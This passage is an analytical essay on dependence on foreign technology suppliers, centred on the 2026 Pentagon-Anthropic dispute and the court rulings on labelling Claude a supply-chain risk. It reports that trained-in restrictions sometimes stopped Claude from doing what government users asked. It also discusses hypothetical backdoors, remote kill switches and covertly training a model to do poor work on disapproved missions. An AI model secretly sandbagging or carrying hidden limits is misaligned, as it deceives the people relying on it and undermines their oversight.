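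In April 2025, Microsoft promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud operations. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if it lost, although nobody has tested whether they could take over. These commitments do more to keep services running than to keep data confidential. In June, a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent.

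European governments can turn to the French company Mistral for AI. France's armed forces ministry has signed a framework agreement with Mistral and plans to run the company's models on French-controlled infrastructure. The servers will probably still use American chips, but these would keep working if the United States stopped exports, unless they contain a licence check or a remote off switch.

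### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government had concerns about an American supplier, Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms in force by January 2026 let the Pentagon use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

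Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but refused to give any supplier a veto. The Pentagon said publicly that it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons without human involvement, so the dispute was mainly about who decides how the military may use Claude.

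On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. That act lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced on social media that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal determination, dated 3 March, rested on two laws. One of them, Section 4713, is part of the 2018 act that also lets the government exclude suppliers such as Acronis.

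| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court that heard the challenge | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
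| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

### The California ruling

The Pentagon based its case on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He warned that the military would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that could contain backdoors, and that Anthropic might try to disable it during an operation. Judge Rita Lin found nothing in the government's records to explain how Anthropic could do this.

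Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has it, or see what users type. The government did not rebut this. The model does not change by itself. Each new version is a separate model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it for real work. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The memo's claim about backdoors therefore belongs on step 1, like China's accusation against Micron.

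The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials distrusted the company mainly because it had criticised them in public. Their conduct supports her conclusion, because officials who expected sabotage would be unlikely to seek an agreement with the company or work with it. The morning after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement, and agencies later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

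Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic a hearing beforehand. She also ruled that the company did not fit the definition in Section 3252. She found that the law gave Hegseth no power to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, though the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI from another supplier.

### The appeals ruling

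Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies on two facts. The first is that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The second is that a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform when needed.

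The California order makes both facts look weaker. In the one refusal it discusses, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a military software company, about the role of its technology.

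Anthropic told the appeals court that Claude has no backdoor or remote kill switch. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version's behaviour through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A later version could have limits that the current one lacks. The judges accepted that Anthropic's motives might be noble but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also accepted a complete exclusion as reasonable, because examining every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain.

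Anthropic could not use a new version to stop an operation already under way, because the Pentagon would first have to install it. The majority is right, though, that the Pentagon cannot keep one version forever without falling behind, and testing a new version might miss a hidden limit, as experiments with planted backdoors have shown. That risk applies equally to models from OpenAI or Google, so it is a better argument for having two suppliers than for excluding one.

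Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the law covers deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

Her warning also matters outside AI, because most software licences restrict how customers may use the product. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean little more than skilfully controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On that reading, a mapping company that enforced a limit on military use might qualify as a supply-chain risk. CCIA, a trade association, had supported Anthropic in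 court, but it describes the ruling fairly.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But they disagreed with her about motive, finding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. Both motives may have contributed, since the sequence of events fits the judges' explanation and the insults in Trump's and Hegseth's announcements fit Lin's.

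Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear the case, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Until a court decides otherwise, Anthropic's victory in California does not lift the exclusion under Section 4713.

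### A published limit and a commander's order

The Pentagon had a serious reason to worry, even if nobody at Anthropic meant any harm. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with Trump, argued in court that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even without any intent to sabotage. Soldiers who plan an operation around a tool need it to work when ordered, and a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a company's permission. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to a limit.

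Anthropic's position is also reasonable. A supplier that knows how its product fails should be able to say what the product is not fit for, as a parachute maker states the maximum load. The military had worked under the two limits for about two years and had granted the company a top-secret clearance. The limits were also only promises in a contract. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used Claude. Restrictions trained into the model, by contrast, take effect without any action by Anthropic.

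Secretly training Claude to do poor work on missions Anthropic disapproved of would have created a backdoor, whereas disclosed limits do not. Government lawyers suggested in California that Anthropic could make such changes "surreptitiously", but they presented no evidence that it had done so.

The Pentagon could have ended its contract and bought another model. It had some reason to go further, because other contractors' products also included Claude, and a ban on direct purchases would not have removed it from those. But Hegseth's original order covered work that had nothing to do with the military. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood in full, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, a loss large enough to make the label a powerful threat in a contract negotiation.

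Using the label that way also makes it less informative. Buyers in other countries can no longer assume that an American designation reflects a danger in the product, just as they cannot assume it of a Chinese one. Suppliers may also wrongly conclude that they should keep quiet about their models' limits, because a company that did so would have avoided the dispute.

### Three questions, answered separately

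| | Can the supplier change the product? | Has it disclosed the limits? | Can the buyer carry on without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 | Yes, through software and data updates | The dependence on American support is public | At first, then less and less well |
| ICC email | Yes, at any time | Yes, sanctions are public | Only with another provider |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Only by supplying a new version | The two contract limits, yes | For a while, with the version it has |

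The first column matters most in an emergency, so a buyer should host the product on its own systems where possible and keep the right to refuse new versions.

When a supplier discloses the limits it places on a product, a buyer can plan for them, but the product may still be unsuitable. A military that wants software without such limits has to settle the terms before it builds operations around the software, and test each version on the tasks it needs. A written list of restrictions helps, but no list can cover every case in which an AI model will refuse.

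The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude, which partly answers the last question, since it evidently did not expect to replace Claude everywhere immediately. Other buyers can test their own dependence before a crisis. For example, an air force could fly for a month without fresh data or parts from the United States, and a ministry could work for a weekend with its American cloud accounts switched off.
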